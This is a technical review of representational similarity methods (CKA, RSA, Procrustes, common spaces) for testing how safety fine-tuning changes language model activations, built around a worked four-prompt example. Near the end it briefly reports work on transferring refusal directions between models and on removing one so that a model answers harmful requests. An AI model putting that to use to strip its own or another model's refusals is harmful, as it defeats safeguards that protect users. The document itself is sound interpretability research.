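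Linear CKA is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator adds up the squared overlap between every coordinate of one model and every coordinate of the other. The score also equals the cosine of the angle between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the two tables of dot products between prompts, when each is written out as one long vector. CKA ignores rotation and overall scale but not the stretching of individual directions. Kornblith and colleagues chose to keep this sensitivity to stretching because networks trained from different random starting points tend to agree on which directions carry the most variation. As *No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes, a high score shows only that the geometry is similar, not that the activations are the same.

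### Four prompts and a gate

Suppose a layer has three coordinates. Axis 1 tracks the topic, axis 2 tracks harmfulness, and axis 3 is unused by these four prompts. Safety fine-tuning then installs a gate that adds 2 on axis 3 whenever a request is harmful.

| Prompt | Base model | Child with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Rob a bank | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 2) |
| Open a bank account | (3, −1, 0) | (3, −1, 0) |
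| Make a poison | (−3, 1, 0) | (−3, 1, 2) |
| Balance a chemical equation | (−3, −1, 0) | (−3, −1, 0) |

The base activations already average zero on every axis. Topic contributes 4 × 3² = 36 to ‖X‖² and harmfulness contributes 4 × 1² = 4, for a total of 40.

Before centring, the squared identity difference is 2² + 2² = 8. The child's values on axis 3 are 2, 0, 2 and 0, with a mean of 1, so centring turns them into 1, −1, 1 and −1. The squared difference falls to 4 because centring removes half of the gate's effect as a constant shift.

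After centring, the child's values on axis 3 are identical to its values on axis 2. The matrix XᵀY therefore contains 36 for topic and a row (0, 4, 4) for harmfulness. Its singular values are 36 and √(4² + 4²) = 5.66, and ‖Y‖² is 44, so the Procrustes leftover is

40 + 44 − 2 × (36 + 5.66) = 0.69.

The rotation hides about 83% of the gate, since 0.69 is 17% of 4. In the child, harmfulness lies along the diagonal between axes 2 and 3, at a distance of √2 from the centre instead of 1. Turning the base model's harmfulness axis by 45° lines it up with that diagonal. Only the difference in length remains, which gives 4 × (√2 − 1)² ≈ 0.69.

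A general linear map does even worse because it can copy axis 2 onto axis 3, which reproduces the gate exactly and leaves a difference of 0.

For CKA, the numerator is 36² + 4² + 4² = 1,328. In the denominator, ‖XᵀX‖ is √(36² + 4²) = 36.22. The child's matrix YᵀY has a 36 and four 4s, so its norm is √(36² + 4 × 4²) = 36.88. The score is 1,328 / (36.22 × 36.88) = 0.994.

RSA does not detect the gate. In the base model, two requests are 2 apart if they are on the same topic, 6 apart if they share only their harmfulness, and 6.32 apart if they share neither. In the child, these distances become 2.83, 6 and 6.63. Their order is the same, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The gate would have to add more than 5.66 to change the order.

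If training halves each prompt's coordinate on the topic axis, every prompt moves by 1.5, and the identity difference is 4 × 1.5² = 9. Allowing a rotation does not reduce this difference, since the minimum over all rotations is also 40 + 13 − 2 × (18 + 4) = 9. CKA is (18² + 4²) / (36.22 × √(9² + 4²)) = 0.953. If training instead rotates the first two axes by 90°, each prompt moves by a squared distance of 20, so the identity difference is 80, but every measure that allows a rotation shows no change.

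Finally, training might erase the harmfulness axis, so that both banking requests move to (3, 0, 0). The identity difference is then 4, the same as for the gate. CKA is 36² / (36.22 × 36), which also rounds to 0.994.

| Change | Identity difference | Procrustes leftover | Linear map, base to child | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate adds 2 on axis 3 | 4 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 | 0.994 |
| Topic axis halved | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.953 |
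| First two axes rotated by 90° | 80 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmfulness axis erased | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.994 |

The CKA column shows that a single score can be misleading when studying safety training. A model that recognises and flags harmful requests gets the same score as one that can no longer tell a request about a bank robbery from one about a bank account. The linear map from base to child also misses the erasure, since multiplying axis 2 by zero is a linear operation. The map from child to base leaves a difference of 4, because the lost distinction can't be recovered from the child's activations.

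### Large features and large gates

Harmfulness accounts for 4 of the 40 units of variation in the base model, or 10%. In CKA's ‖XᵀX‖² it accounts for 16 of 1,312, about 1.2%, because CKA squares the amounts of variation, which are already sums of squares. A direction with three times the spread of another therefore counts 81 times as much. If the topic axis ran from −30 to 30 instead of −3 to 3, the gate would lower CKA by less than one part in a million.

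Real language models do have a few enormous coordinates. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5, a model of a different design, using pairs of related words. CKA in the middle layers was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.81 for versions with random, untrained weights. Procrustes similarity was also far higher for the untrained versions. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a handful of very large activation dimensions. A measure that compares only each item's nearest neighbours in the two models gave the sensible order, scoring the trained models at 0.18 to 0.30 and the untrained ones at 0.05 to 0.06.

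In that study, the large coordinates made two unrelated models look more different than they probably are. They would more likely make a parent and child look too similar, because the child inherits them almost unchanged. The first token of a text often causes these large coordinates. When Cárdenas Piepereit averaged activations over all tokens, almost any two words, even random pairs, had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 until the first position was dropped.

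CKA can also exaggerate a gate. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed what happens when part of a dataset moves a distance c in one direction and the rest stays put, which is exactly what a gate does. As c grows, CKA between the original and altered data approaches

[ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²] × √P.

ρ is the share of points that do not move, and m is their mean. P is the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the data effectively occupy. In the example, half of the points do not move, so the first factor is 1. Their mean is (0, −1, 0), the average squared length of an activation is 10, and P is 40²/1,312 = 1.22. The limit is therefore 1 × 0.1 × 1.10 = 0.11. A gate that adds 10 instead of 2 already lowers CKA to 0.43.

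So a low score does not establish reshaping. The larger gate leaves the topic and harmfulness axes unchanged and affects the same two prompts. As Davari and colleagues point out, such a shift could even have no effect on the next layer, if none of that layer's weights took input from that direction.

Centring causes a different problem, because it removes any vector that is added to every row. If a researcher uses only harmful requests, the gate adds the same vector to every row, so all five measures show no change. They also show no change when training adds one fixed vector to every activation. Researchers should therefore report the shift in the mean separately and include both harmful and harmless requests in the test prompts.

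### Fitting the map on neutral prompts

A map can absorb the gate only if the data used to fit it contain the gate. Fitting the map on neutral text and freezing it before the safety prompts should therefore keep the gate detectable. Neuroscientists similarly fit a map on brain responses to films, then apply it unchanged to later tasks.

Suppose six neutral prompts have base activations (±3, 0, 0), (0, ±0.5, 0) and (0, 0, ±1). The two on axis 2 might be a summary of a heist film, which sounds somewhat alarming, and a recipe. The gate's threshold is above 0.5, so it stays shut for all six prompts and the child's activations are identical to the base model's. XᵀY is then diagonal, with entries 18, 0.5 and 2, and the best rotation is the identity. No other linear map fits perfectly, even without the restriction to rotations. When the researcher applies the frozen map to the four original prompts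 and subtracts the neutral averages instead of recentring, the difference is the full 8.

The neutral prompts have to produce activations that vary along every axis, for the same reason that experiments with a narrow range of pictures provide poor data for aligning brains. If the prompts varied only in topic, axes 2 and 3 would be unconstrained, and the measured difference on the safety prompts could be anything from 4.7 to 27.3, depending on which rotation the software returned. Fitting a map for a layer with 4,096 coordinates takes far more than 4,096 varied activations, but ordinary text supplies these quickly because every token position yields one.

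The method also depends on the threshold. If training had copied harmfulness onto axis 3 in proportion for all text, the heist film would show a small amount of the same change, and the map would absorb part of it. Identity comparison on the neutral prompts would detect this.

Wu and Khosla used the same logic to compare 16 language models. They fitted Procrustes and linear maps between models on intact sentences, then gave one model altered sentences without refitting the maps. Changing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle" greatly weakened the correspondence, but swapping who did what to whom barely affected it. RSA showed the same pattern, and the negation change lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. A frozen map can therefore detect sensitivity to one specific property of the input, even between models with different parent models.

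Their results also show how much an overall score can miss. On web text, RSA was about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences, but about 0.10 when they counted only pairs among each sentence's closest neighbours (roughly the nearest 0.5%). The two banking requests probably sit close together in a real model, so the distinctions that matter for safety may be among those a global score captures worst.

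### Similarity scores as guides to behaviour

Because the worked example is artificial, a measure could fail on it and still track what real models do. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tests this on real models by checking whether measures are sensitive to changes that affect what a model can do and insensitive to changes that don't.

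In one experiment, researchers deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, an early language model for analysing text, starting with those along which activations varied least. They then trained a probe on what remained to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. CKA detected the change only after 97% of the directions were gone, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Procrustes distance detected it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%. If two representations differ only in how far they extend along each direction, Procrustes distance adds up the squared differences in length, while CKA depends on fourth powers of length and so almost ignores the directions along which they extend least.

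A second experiment more closely resembles comparing a base model with its descendants. Ding and colleagues took 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, all fine-tuned on the same task with different seeds. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on a set of trick questions ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The researchers measured how far each model's activations on the ordinary data were from those of the best model, then correlated that distance with the loss of accuracy on the trick questions. The rank correlation was 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. Activations on ordinary inputs therefore contained some information about behaviour on unusual ones, which is encouraging for predicting refusals from neutral text. But when pretraining seeds also varied, no measure had a correlation above 0.25.

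CKA was slightly better than Procrustes distance at tracking differences between layers of different depth, where the changes are large. It is weaker at detecting small but consequential changes, and a gate is likely to be one of those.

Davari and colleagues modified networks so that their CKA scores became high or low while their outputs hardly changed. This shows that CKA scores don't always reflect how a network functions, although ordinary fine-tuning does not optimize for such a mismatch.

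Superposition, the storage of more features than a network has neurons, causes a different problem. Two networks can represent the same features but combine them differently in their neurons. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) give an example in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. If one network devotes a neuron to each feature and another blends three features equally in each neuron, the best match between individual neurons has a correlation of only 1/√3, or 0.58. They also trained pairs of small networks to represent 64 features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons, and found that networks with different seeds did arrange shared features differently. With 16 or 32 neurons, matching scores rose sharply after they separated the features with sparse autoencoders, which re-express each activation as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. With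 8 neurons the score fell, possibly because the two networks had kept different features.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives formulas for the same deflation in RSA, linear CKA and regression, so matching neurons by rotation or comparing distances does not avoid it. The deflation should be much smaller between a parent and its child, because the child starts with its parent's arrangement. It would matter more in a common space built from both Llama and Qwen models.

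*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) responds to these criticisms by clarifying what the scores mean. It shows that several popular measures amount to the average similarity between the linear decoders one could fit to the two representations, taken over many decoding targets. This is a fair defence of the scores as general summaries. However, only a few decoding targets matter for safety, and the average can stay high even when the similarity for harmfulness drops sharply.

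*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as equivalent if each contains all the information about the input that the other does, regardless of their geometry. By that standard, the gate, the halved axis and the rotation all leave the representation equivalent to the base model's, and only the erasure counts as a difference. This fits the intuition behind gating quite well, because a gate acts on information that was already there. But it also means the measure can't detect the gate, which is the change a safety researcher most wants to find.

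*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) tries to improve on CKA with a version that accounts for the curved surface on which activations tend to lie. Any measure needs to be tested on cases where the right answer is known. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for such measures, sometimes creates these cases by constructing groups of models that are similar within each group and different between groups. A researcher could do the same here by taking copies of one base model, installing a gate by hand in some, retraining the others so heavily that their geometry must change, and checking which measures distinguish the two groups. Even a good measure would need to be used alongside behavioural tests, because comparing activations and comparing outputs each give only a partial view, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) argues.

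### Controls

A leftover difference is hard to interpret without something to compare it to. Four controls cover most of the ways a comparison of base and safety-trained models can go wrong.

The researcher should score every fitted map on held-out prompts, as in brain alignment. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues) found that the more freedom a map has, the more inputs it takes for the distance to stabilize. Scores that don't require fitting a map also need a lot of data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), which compared image models, found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, but a version focused on small distances needed 30,000. Many sets of harmful requests contain only a few hundred prompts.

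Retraining with new seeds shows how much of a difference is accidental. If the researcher repeats the same safety fine-tuning from the same base model with the data in a different order, the resulting models will not be identical. Their similarity to one another sets a noise ceiling, the highest agreement to expect when nothing systematic differs. Differences between seeds are not pure noise, as the 100 BERT models showed, so it is worth checking that the retrained models also refuse at similar rates.

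Comparing the safety fine-tune with a benign one of equal size separates the effect of safety data from the effect of training in general. The benign run should start from the same base model and use the same learning rate and number of examples and steps, but its data should contain no refusals. Without this comparison, a researcher cannot rule out general drift as an explanation for the rotations that Tsatsos measured.

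Finally, both models should receive exactly the same tokens, to avoid the formatting effect that Nakamura measured. No format matches both models' training equally well, but running the comparison twice, once with plain text for both models and once with the template for both, at least shows whether the conclusion depends on the format.

Clustering methods applied to many models in one common space assume that the distance between two models is never greater than the total distance through a third. Williams and colleagues point out that CKA and RSA violate this assumption. For example, if one model represents only topic and another represents only harmfulness, they are 1 apart when distance is 1 − CKA. A third model that represents both equally strongly is 0.293 from each, so the distance through it totals only 0.586. Using the angle whose cosine is CKA as the distance fixes the problem,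 because the first two models are then 90° apart and each is 45° from the third.

### What each hypothesis predicts

No single number separates reshaping from gating, but comparing results on neutral and harmful prompts nearly does. Reshaping should produce a difference on both, while gating should produce one mainly on harmful prompts. The table assumes that the controls are in place, that the gate has a threshold, and that "small" means no larger than the difference the benign fine-tune produces. It includes pure rotation because several measures cannot distinguish it from no change.

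| Measure | Reshaping | Gating | Pure rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity difference, neutral prompts | Large | Small | Large |
| Identity difference, harmful prompts | Large, in many directions | Large, in one or a few directions | Large |
| Procrustes leftover, map fitted on the safety prompts | Large | Small, because the rotation absorbs most of a modest gate | Zero |
| Procrustes leftover, map fitted on neutral prompts and tested on harmful ones | Large, and also large on held-out neutral prompts | Large, but small on held-out neutral prompts | Zero |
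| Linear map fitted on the safety prompts, tested on held-out ones | Small if the change is a stretch or shear, otherwise large | Small if the gate's output follows harmfulness in a straight line, larger if it depends on a combination of features | Zero |
| RSA | Falls if many distances change order | Close to 1 unless the gate is very large | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Falls if the high-variance directions change, otherwise close to 1 | Close to 1 for a small gate, low for a large one | 1 |

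## Common spaces built across many neural networks

Comparing one base model with its safety-trained descendant can show that something changed on harmful prompts, but not whether safety training changes other models in the same way. Llama and Qwen models don't share a coordinate system, so a researcher can't simply average the changes in both. Several groups have built common spaces for neural networks, much as hyperalignment does for brains. Most of them wanted to know how similar independently trained models are, so their methods need some adapting to measure what one stage of training does.

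### One rotation for each model

The standard method is generalized Procrustes analysis (GPA), which statisticians have used since the 1970s. It minimizes the same quantity as hyperalignment, now with a matrix of activations Xₘ and a rotation Ωₘ for each model m, and a consensus matrix U:

Σₘ ‖XₘΩₘ − U‖².

The algorithm alternates between two steps. One step fixes the rotations and sets U to its best value, the mean of the rotated matrices. The other fixes U and finds the best rotation for each model by solving the ordinary Procrustes problem against U. Neither step can increase the total, so the procedure converges, although sometimes only to a local optimum. If it starts from the mean of all the matrices, the order of the models doesn't matter, unlike in the sequential version that neuroscientists often use.

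Models of different widths need a common number of dimensions before they can be aligned. Some researchers pad the narrower matrices with zeros, which leaves every distance between activations unchanged. Others keep only the directions along which each model's activations vary most. This is risky for studying safety training because a small gate may write to a direction that varies little on ordinary text, and the reduction would discard that direction.

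*Multi-way Representation Alignment* (Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues, 2026) compares GPA with fitting a separate map for every pair of models. Twenty models need 190 pairwise maps, but only 20 rotations into a common space. Pairwise maps can also be inconsistent, since mapping from Llama to Qwen and then to Gemma may give a different result from mapping Llama directly to Gemma. With a common space, the map from model n to model m is ΩₙΩₘᵀ, whatever the route.

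Adding models to the group can also improve the match between two of its members. Achara and colleagues took two image classifiers that matched poorly because they had learned from very different views of the same picture collection. They trained a linear probe on one classifier and applied it to the other through the common space. The probe's accuracy rose steadily as they added ordinary models to the group. They also found that adding a new model to the existing space by fitting one rotation worked nearly as well as refitting everything, so a researcher could build the space once and add each new safety-trained model as it appears.

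### Preserving geometry or maximizing agreement

Because rotations preserve distances, GPA can't remove differences in which inputs each model represents as similar. Generalized canonical correlation analysis (GCCA) can remove more of these differences because it allows any linear map Φₘ for each model. It minimizes the squared differences between the mapped activations of all pairs of models. Mapping every activation to zero would make these squared differences zero, so GCCA also requires the sum of ΦₘᵀΦₘ over the models to equal the identity matrix. The resulting maps favour directions in which the models' activations are similar and suppress the others.

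Achara and colleagues found that GCCA does better than GPA at retrieval, which means finding the same input in another model. But GCCA distorts the geometry, which GPA avoids. In a test with ten multilingual models, they clustered short user requests by intent and scored the clusters from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The average score was 0.198 both before and after GPA.

Their corrected method, geometry-corrected Procrustes alignment (GCPA), is meant to combine both benefits. It runs GPA first and scales each rotated activation to length 1. For each input, it averages these vectors over the models to get a consensus direction. A small neural network, shared by all the models, then learns to move each vector towards the consensus for its input, with a penalty for turning it too far from its GPA direction. GCPA improved retrieval between models on several datasets.

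Plain GPA seems the better choice for studying safety training, because GCCA and GCPA both treat disagreement between models as an error to reduce, and that disagreement is what the researcher wants to measure. Suppose half the models in a group have a gate that responds to harmful requests. GCCA would tend to suppress the gate's direction, because nothing in the other half varies with it. GCPA would suppress it less, but its training objective still rewards moving the two halves together.

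### Comparing models input by input

RSA and CKA produce one score for a whole set of prompts. In a common space, every model has a position for each input, so it is possible to see which inputs the models disagree about. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, do this with the same alternating algorithm, and call the consensus a barycenter. They fit the rotations on one set of inputs, freeze them, and apply them to new inputs. The agreement score for input j is

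Sⱼ = the average of cos(yₚⱼ, y_qⱼ) over all pairs of models p and q,

where yₚⱼ is the rotated activation of model p. Because the rotations are frozen, the score for one prompt doesn't depend on which other prompts are in the test set.

Saha and colleagues built a common space from 12 language models in four families and tested it on 300 held-out inputs. For nine of the models, an input's nearest match in another model was the same input at least 85% of the time, compared with 0.3% by chance. The rate was only 55% to 70% for the other three, all Qwen models. Rotation makes the models similar enough to match inputs, but large differences remain, as their values along individual axes of the space had a correlation of only about 0.5.

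Among image models, agreement was highest for pictures that were typical examples of their category. A harmful request could therefore score low simply because it is unusual. It would help to average separately over pairs of base models, pairs of trained models, and mixed pairs. If safety training moves a request the same way in every model, agreement between base and trained models should fall, while agreement among trained models should stay about as high as among base models. If training moves the request differently in each model, agreement among trained models should fall too.

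In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) cite hyperalignment as a forerunner and also record a leftover difference for each input and each model, which is the distance between the model's rotated activation and the consensus. They used four vision models and 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. On images with small leftover differences, the vision models' geometry matched that of language models given the captions up to twice as well as it did on other images. The language models weren't used to fit the space, so the leftover differences can't be only fitting noise.

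They also rebuilt the consensus from three vision models and projected the fourth into it. The more the three disagreed on an image, the further the fourth tended to be from their consensus, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.43. One of the four models was a fine-tuned version of another, so this is a rare case of a parent and child in one common space, but the analysis treats them as separate models and doesn't isolate what fine-tuning changed.

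### When a rotation is enough

GPA is useful only if models differ mainly by a rotation. The clearest evidence that they do comes from copies of a small model trained from different random seeds. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets, and nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one version's activations and used it to reconstruct another's. The reconstruction was worse than always guessing the mean activation. After a single Procrustes rotation, the share of variance explained was within 0.025 of the share the autoencoder explained on the version it was trained on.

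The rotations looked random, because their measured distance from the identity map was within 0.1% of the distance expected for a random rotation of a 512-dimensional space, which is about √(2 × 512) = 32. Separately trained models therefore start with no usable correspondence between coordinates, even when they share a design and training data. McCann also reports that rotations account for differences between checkpoints of a single training run. A fine-tuned model's coordinates may therefore not match its parent's, although pretraining changes a model's parameters much more than safety fine-tuning normally does.

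*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compared models from different families. For each word, it computed a vector, the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. It fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words, then used the rotation to map the vectors for 300 other words from one model to the other. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy", and by more than that of "carburetor". The paper compared these side effects for each mapped vector with those of the receiving model's own vector for the same word. In late layers, the rank correlation was 0.72 with a rotation and 0.78 with the best linear map. Halfway through the network, it was 0.78 and 0.85.

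Between language models, a rotation recovered about 92% of what the best linear map achieved. Murphy and Brostow's range of 81% to 92% also covers an image generator and image classifiers. Most of the gap comes from differences in how far the models extend along each axis. Rescaling each model by its own pattern of variation raised the two figures to 0.77 and 0.84.

They also give a reason not to treat such stretching as an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Many language models rescale each activation to a fixed length before a layer uses it. If that length is √2, the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) become (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (1, 1). If we double the first axis before rescaling, the third becomes (1.26, 0.63), but the other two results don't change. No linear adjustment to the next layer can undo this, because any adjustment that leaves the first two activations unchanged also leaves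 the third unchanged. A linear adjustment can undo a rotation, because rotations don't change an activation's length. A stretch therefore changes what the model computes, and a common space built from rotations preserves it.

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* when they aligned five base models from different developers, including Mamba, which doesn't use attention. At the final layer, GPA matched held-out inputs between models with an accuracy of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.82 to 0.85 for separate linear maps between pairs of models. In the middle layers, GPA's accuracy was only 0.26 to 0.40, while the pairwise maps reached 0.56 to 0.67. GPA was also more accurate at the embedding layer, before any processing, but Gabriel and colleagues attributed this to the inputs sharing words.

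This failure matters because the refusal circuits that Frank found start in intermediate layers, but it may partly reflect the method. In the middle layers of the four transformers, two directions held at least 98% of the variance. GPA minimizes squared differences, so these two directions would largely determine the rotation, whereas an unrestricted linear map fits each output coordinate separately. Each fit also used only 128 short inputs. Murphy and Brostow's rotations worked well at middle depth with 6,000 words, and their word vectors rarely had the outlier coordinates that the pair found in several models' ordinary activations. A researcher working on middle layers should probably rescale the dominant directions and use far more text.

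### Separating shared changes from peculiar ones

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports how far the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts turned between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. It turned by 17° to 39° in three families of models and by 73° in Gemma-3. Gemma-3 seems unusual, but because each angle compares only a base model with its tuned version, we can't tell from the angles whether the other three families changed in the same way.

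A common space could answer this, but if every model, base or trained, gets its own rotation, the rotation for a trained model can absorb part of what training changed, as in the four-prompt example. Differences between families may also hide the effect of training. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) aligned models trained on different languages, and the difference left after alignment at one layer was 79% to 93% as large as the target activations. By contrast, the cosine similarity of 0.98 that Chopra measured in a late layer after safety fine-tuning corresponds to a change of about 20% of an activation's length. The gap is large, although these figures come from different models and aren't strictly comparable.

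One solution is to fit a single rotation for each family on the base model and apply it to the trained version as well. For family i and a given prompt, let xᵢ be the base model's activation, yᵢ the trained model's, and Rᵢ the family's rotation. The change in the common space is

δᵢ = (yᵢ − xᵢ)Rᵢ.

It has exactly the same length as the difference from an identity comparison, so the map hides nothing, but it is now in coordinates that all the families share. The mean over families, δ̄, estimates the shared change, and δᵢ − δ̄ is the part peculiar to family i. Their squared sizes add up:

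average ‖δᵢ‖² = ‖δ̄‖² + average ‖δᵢ − δ̄‖².

Some of the change will look shared by chance. If five families each move a distance of 1 in unrelated directions, the squared length of their mean change is still about 1/5, so 20% of the change would look shared. Comparing each family's change with the mean change of the other families avoids this, because the expected cosine is zero when the changes are unrelated.

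The opposite error, in which an inaccurate rotation makes a shared change look specific to one model family, is harder to rule out. Poor alignment creates spurious differences between brains in the same way. If a gate writes to a direction that neutral text hardly uses, the text can't determine how to rotate that direction, so identical gates in two families may not match after rotation. This problem should be smaller in later layers, where the change has to raise the probability of words such as "sorry" and "can't", which ordinary text contains. Including everyday refusals between people in the neutral text would also help. Finding a shared change would therefore be good evidence of a common mechanism, but failing to find one would be weak evidence against it.

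### A population study of safety training

The full study would start with several families of models, each with a base model and at least one safety-trained version. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) lists more than 40 pairs of released base and aligned models that the study could draw on. But developers train their assistants on many things besides safety, so released pairs can't isolate the effect of safety training. To isolate it, the researcher would also have to train some versions on safety data and others on benign data, with the controls that a comparison of a single pair needs.

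Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, offer a design to copy. They pretrained 75 base models, using 25 collections of data and three random seeds for each collection. They then gave each base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, to produce 150 models. Comparing the two trained copies of a base model with models from separate pretraining runs shows how much depends on the pretraining run. In their behavioural tests, which jailbreaks worked on a model depended mostly on its pretraining run. The two copies of a base model should therefore count as repeat measurements of one subject, not as two independent subjects. The trained models are public, so other researchers could record their activations.

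The next step is to fit the common space on neutral text. Coverage matters here as much as it does with films. When Gabriel and colleagues left code and foreign languages out of the fit, accuracy on them was 0.45. Including them raised it to 0.84 and lowered accuracy on other text by only 0.02. So the neutral text should cover the kinds of writing the safety prompts use, including code if some of the prompts ask for malware.

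The researcher also has to decide which layers to match, because models have different numbers of them. Matching by relative depth is simple, but a computation that occurs halfway through one model may occur later in another. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) lets several layers of one model correspond to several layers of the other. This is more realistic, but the more flexible map can more easily mask a change in the depth at which a computation occurs.

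With the rotations frozen, the researcher would run held-out harmful prompts and similar harmless ones through every model and compute the changes. Gating and reshaping predict the same patterns here as they do for a single pair. As in the brain studies, the changes should also repeat on new inputs and predict an outside measure, here refusal rates in model families left out when fitting the prediction. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) shows one way to analyse such a population, by measuring how well each model's geometry fits human judgments of concepts and then using a regression to separate the contributions of instruction tuning, model size and other properties. Instruction-tuned models fitted better, and their concepts formed tighter categories, which hints that post-training does some reshaping unrelated to safety.

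A large difference may still have no effect on behaviour. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, the large leftover differences did little harm to retrieval, and 93% of their size lay outside the ten directions that the target model used most. But a gate could also lie outside those directions, so the size and location of a difference can't show whether it matters. The last step therefore has to be an intervention. The researcher would compute the shared change from all families except one, rotate it into the coordinates of the family left out, and add it to that family's base model. If the change is part of a common mechanism, adding it should make the base model refuse more often, and subtracting it from the trained version should make that version refuse less often. Random vectors of the same length and the shared change from the benign fine-tunes would serve as controls.

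Parts of this step already work between pairs of models. Murphy and Brostow extracted vectors for seven character traits from four instruction-tuned models and moved them between models using rotations fitted only on ordinary words. On average, a transferred vector had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) transferred a refusal direction from a transformer to a model without attention, and removing that direction from the second model made it answer harmful requests. However, the rotation was fitted on harmful and harmless prompts, so the fitting data already contained the contrast it was meant to transfer.

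### The closest existing work

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used this full design, but several have done parts of it. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues learn maps between a base model and its fine-tuned version that can switch behaviours on and off, but each map covers only one pair of models and is a flexible neural network instead of a rotation. *SharedSAE* (2026) fits one dictionary of features to five language models, all of them base models. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) fits maps between image generators on benign prompts alone, then uses them to transfer a safety direction from one generator to another.

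*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) is closer in structure to a study of safety fine-tuning, because it tests whether a particular kind of training makes models less alike. It uses generalized Procrustes analysis (GPA) to build a consensus from 18 medical models and measures each model's distance from it. The models farthest from the consensus also agreed least with the other 17, which is almost guaranteed because the consensus is the average of all 18.

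The closest attempt with language models is an undated research sketch, *Do Language Models Share Unsafe Directions in Activation Space?* For each of seven models, it computes the difference between average activations on 300 unsafe prompts and 300 safe ones. It then uses linear maps fitted on 3,000 benign instructions to move these vectors into the space of a reference model, and takes the main direction they share as a "universal" safety vector. The individual vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.72 with it.

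The universal vector separated safe from unsafe prompts better than a model's own vector in two of the seven models and worse in the other five. In LLaMA2-13B-Chat, the AUC fell from 0.85 with the model's own vector to 0.23 with the universal one, which usually ranked safe prompts as more unsafe than the unsafe ones. The sketch attributes this to differences in how developers trained the models, but it can't test that explanation. Its three small Pythia models share one reference space, its four larger instruction-tuned or chat models share another, and it doesn't compare any model before and after safety training.

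## Whole-layer comparisons of models before and after training

Measuring how far training moved each layer requires only a model and its earlier version, whereas a population study requires many models. Several groups have run the same text through both versions and computed a similarity score for every layer, usually linear CKA. Most of them studied training in reasoning or another task. As of December 2026, no published study seems to report CKA, RSA or Procrustes scores comparing a base model with copies trained only for safety, so conclusions about safety training must mostly be inferred from other kinds of training.

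### Reinforcement learning and the stage before it

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) followed three 8-billion-parameter models through mid-training and then reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Mid-training continues pretraining on a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture, in this case about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code and science with some web text and conversation. The researchers gave each version of a model the same prompts, 200 each from Wikipedia, the web text collection C4, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They averaged each prompt's activations over all token positions and computed linear CKA at every layer.

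The table gives the lowest score at any layer. For mid-training, it gives only the text on which each model changed most.

| Model | Reinforcement learning, Wikipedia | Reinforcement learning, C4 | Reinforcement learning, GSM8K | Mid-training, largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | about 0.63 (last layer, GSM8K) |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 | about 0.71 (layer 29, C4) |
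| Nemotron-H | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9993 | about 0.41 (layer 48, GSM8K) |

Mid-training changed the geometry of all three models, but where the changes occurred and on which text differed between models. Reinforcement learning left the geometry almost unchanged. Mid-training also changed Granite's parameters far more, by 17.5% of their overall size compared with 0.03% for reinforcement learning.

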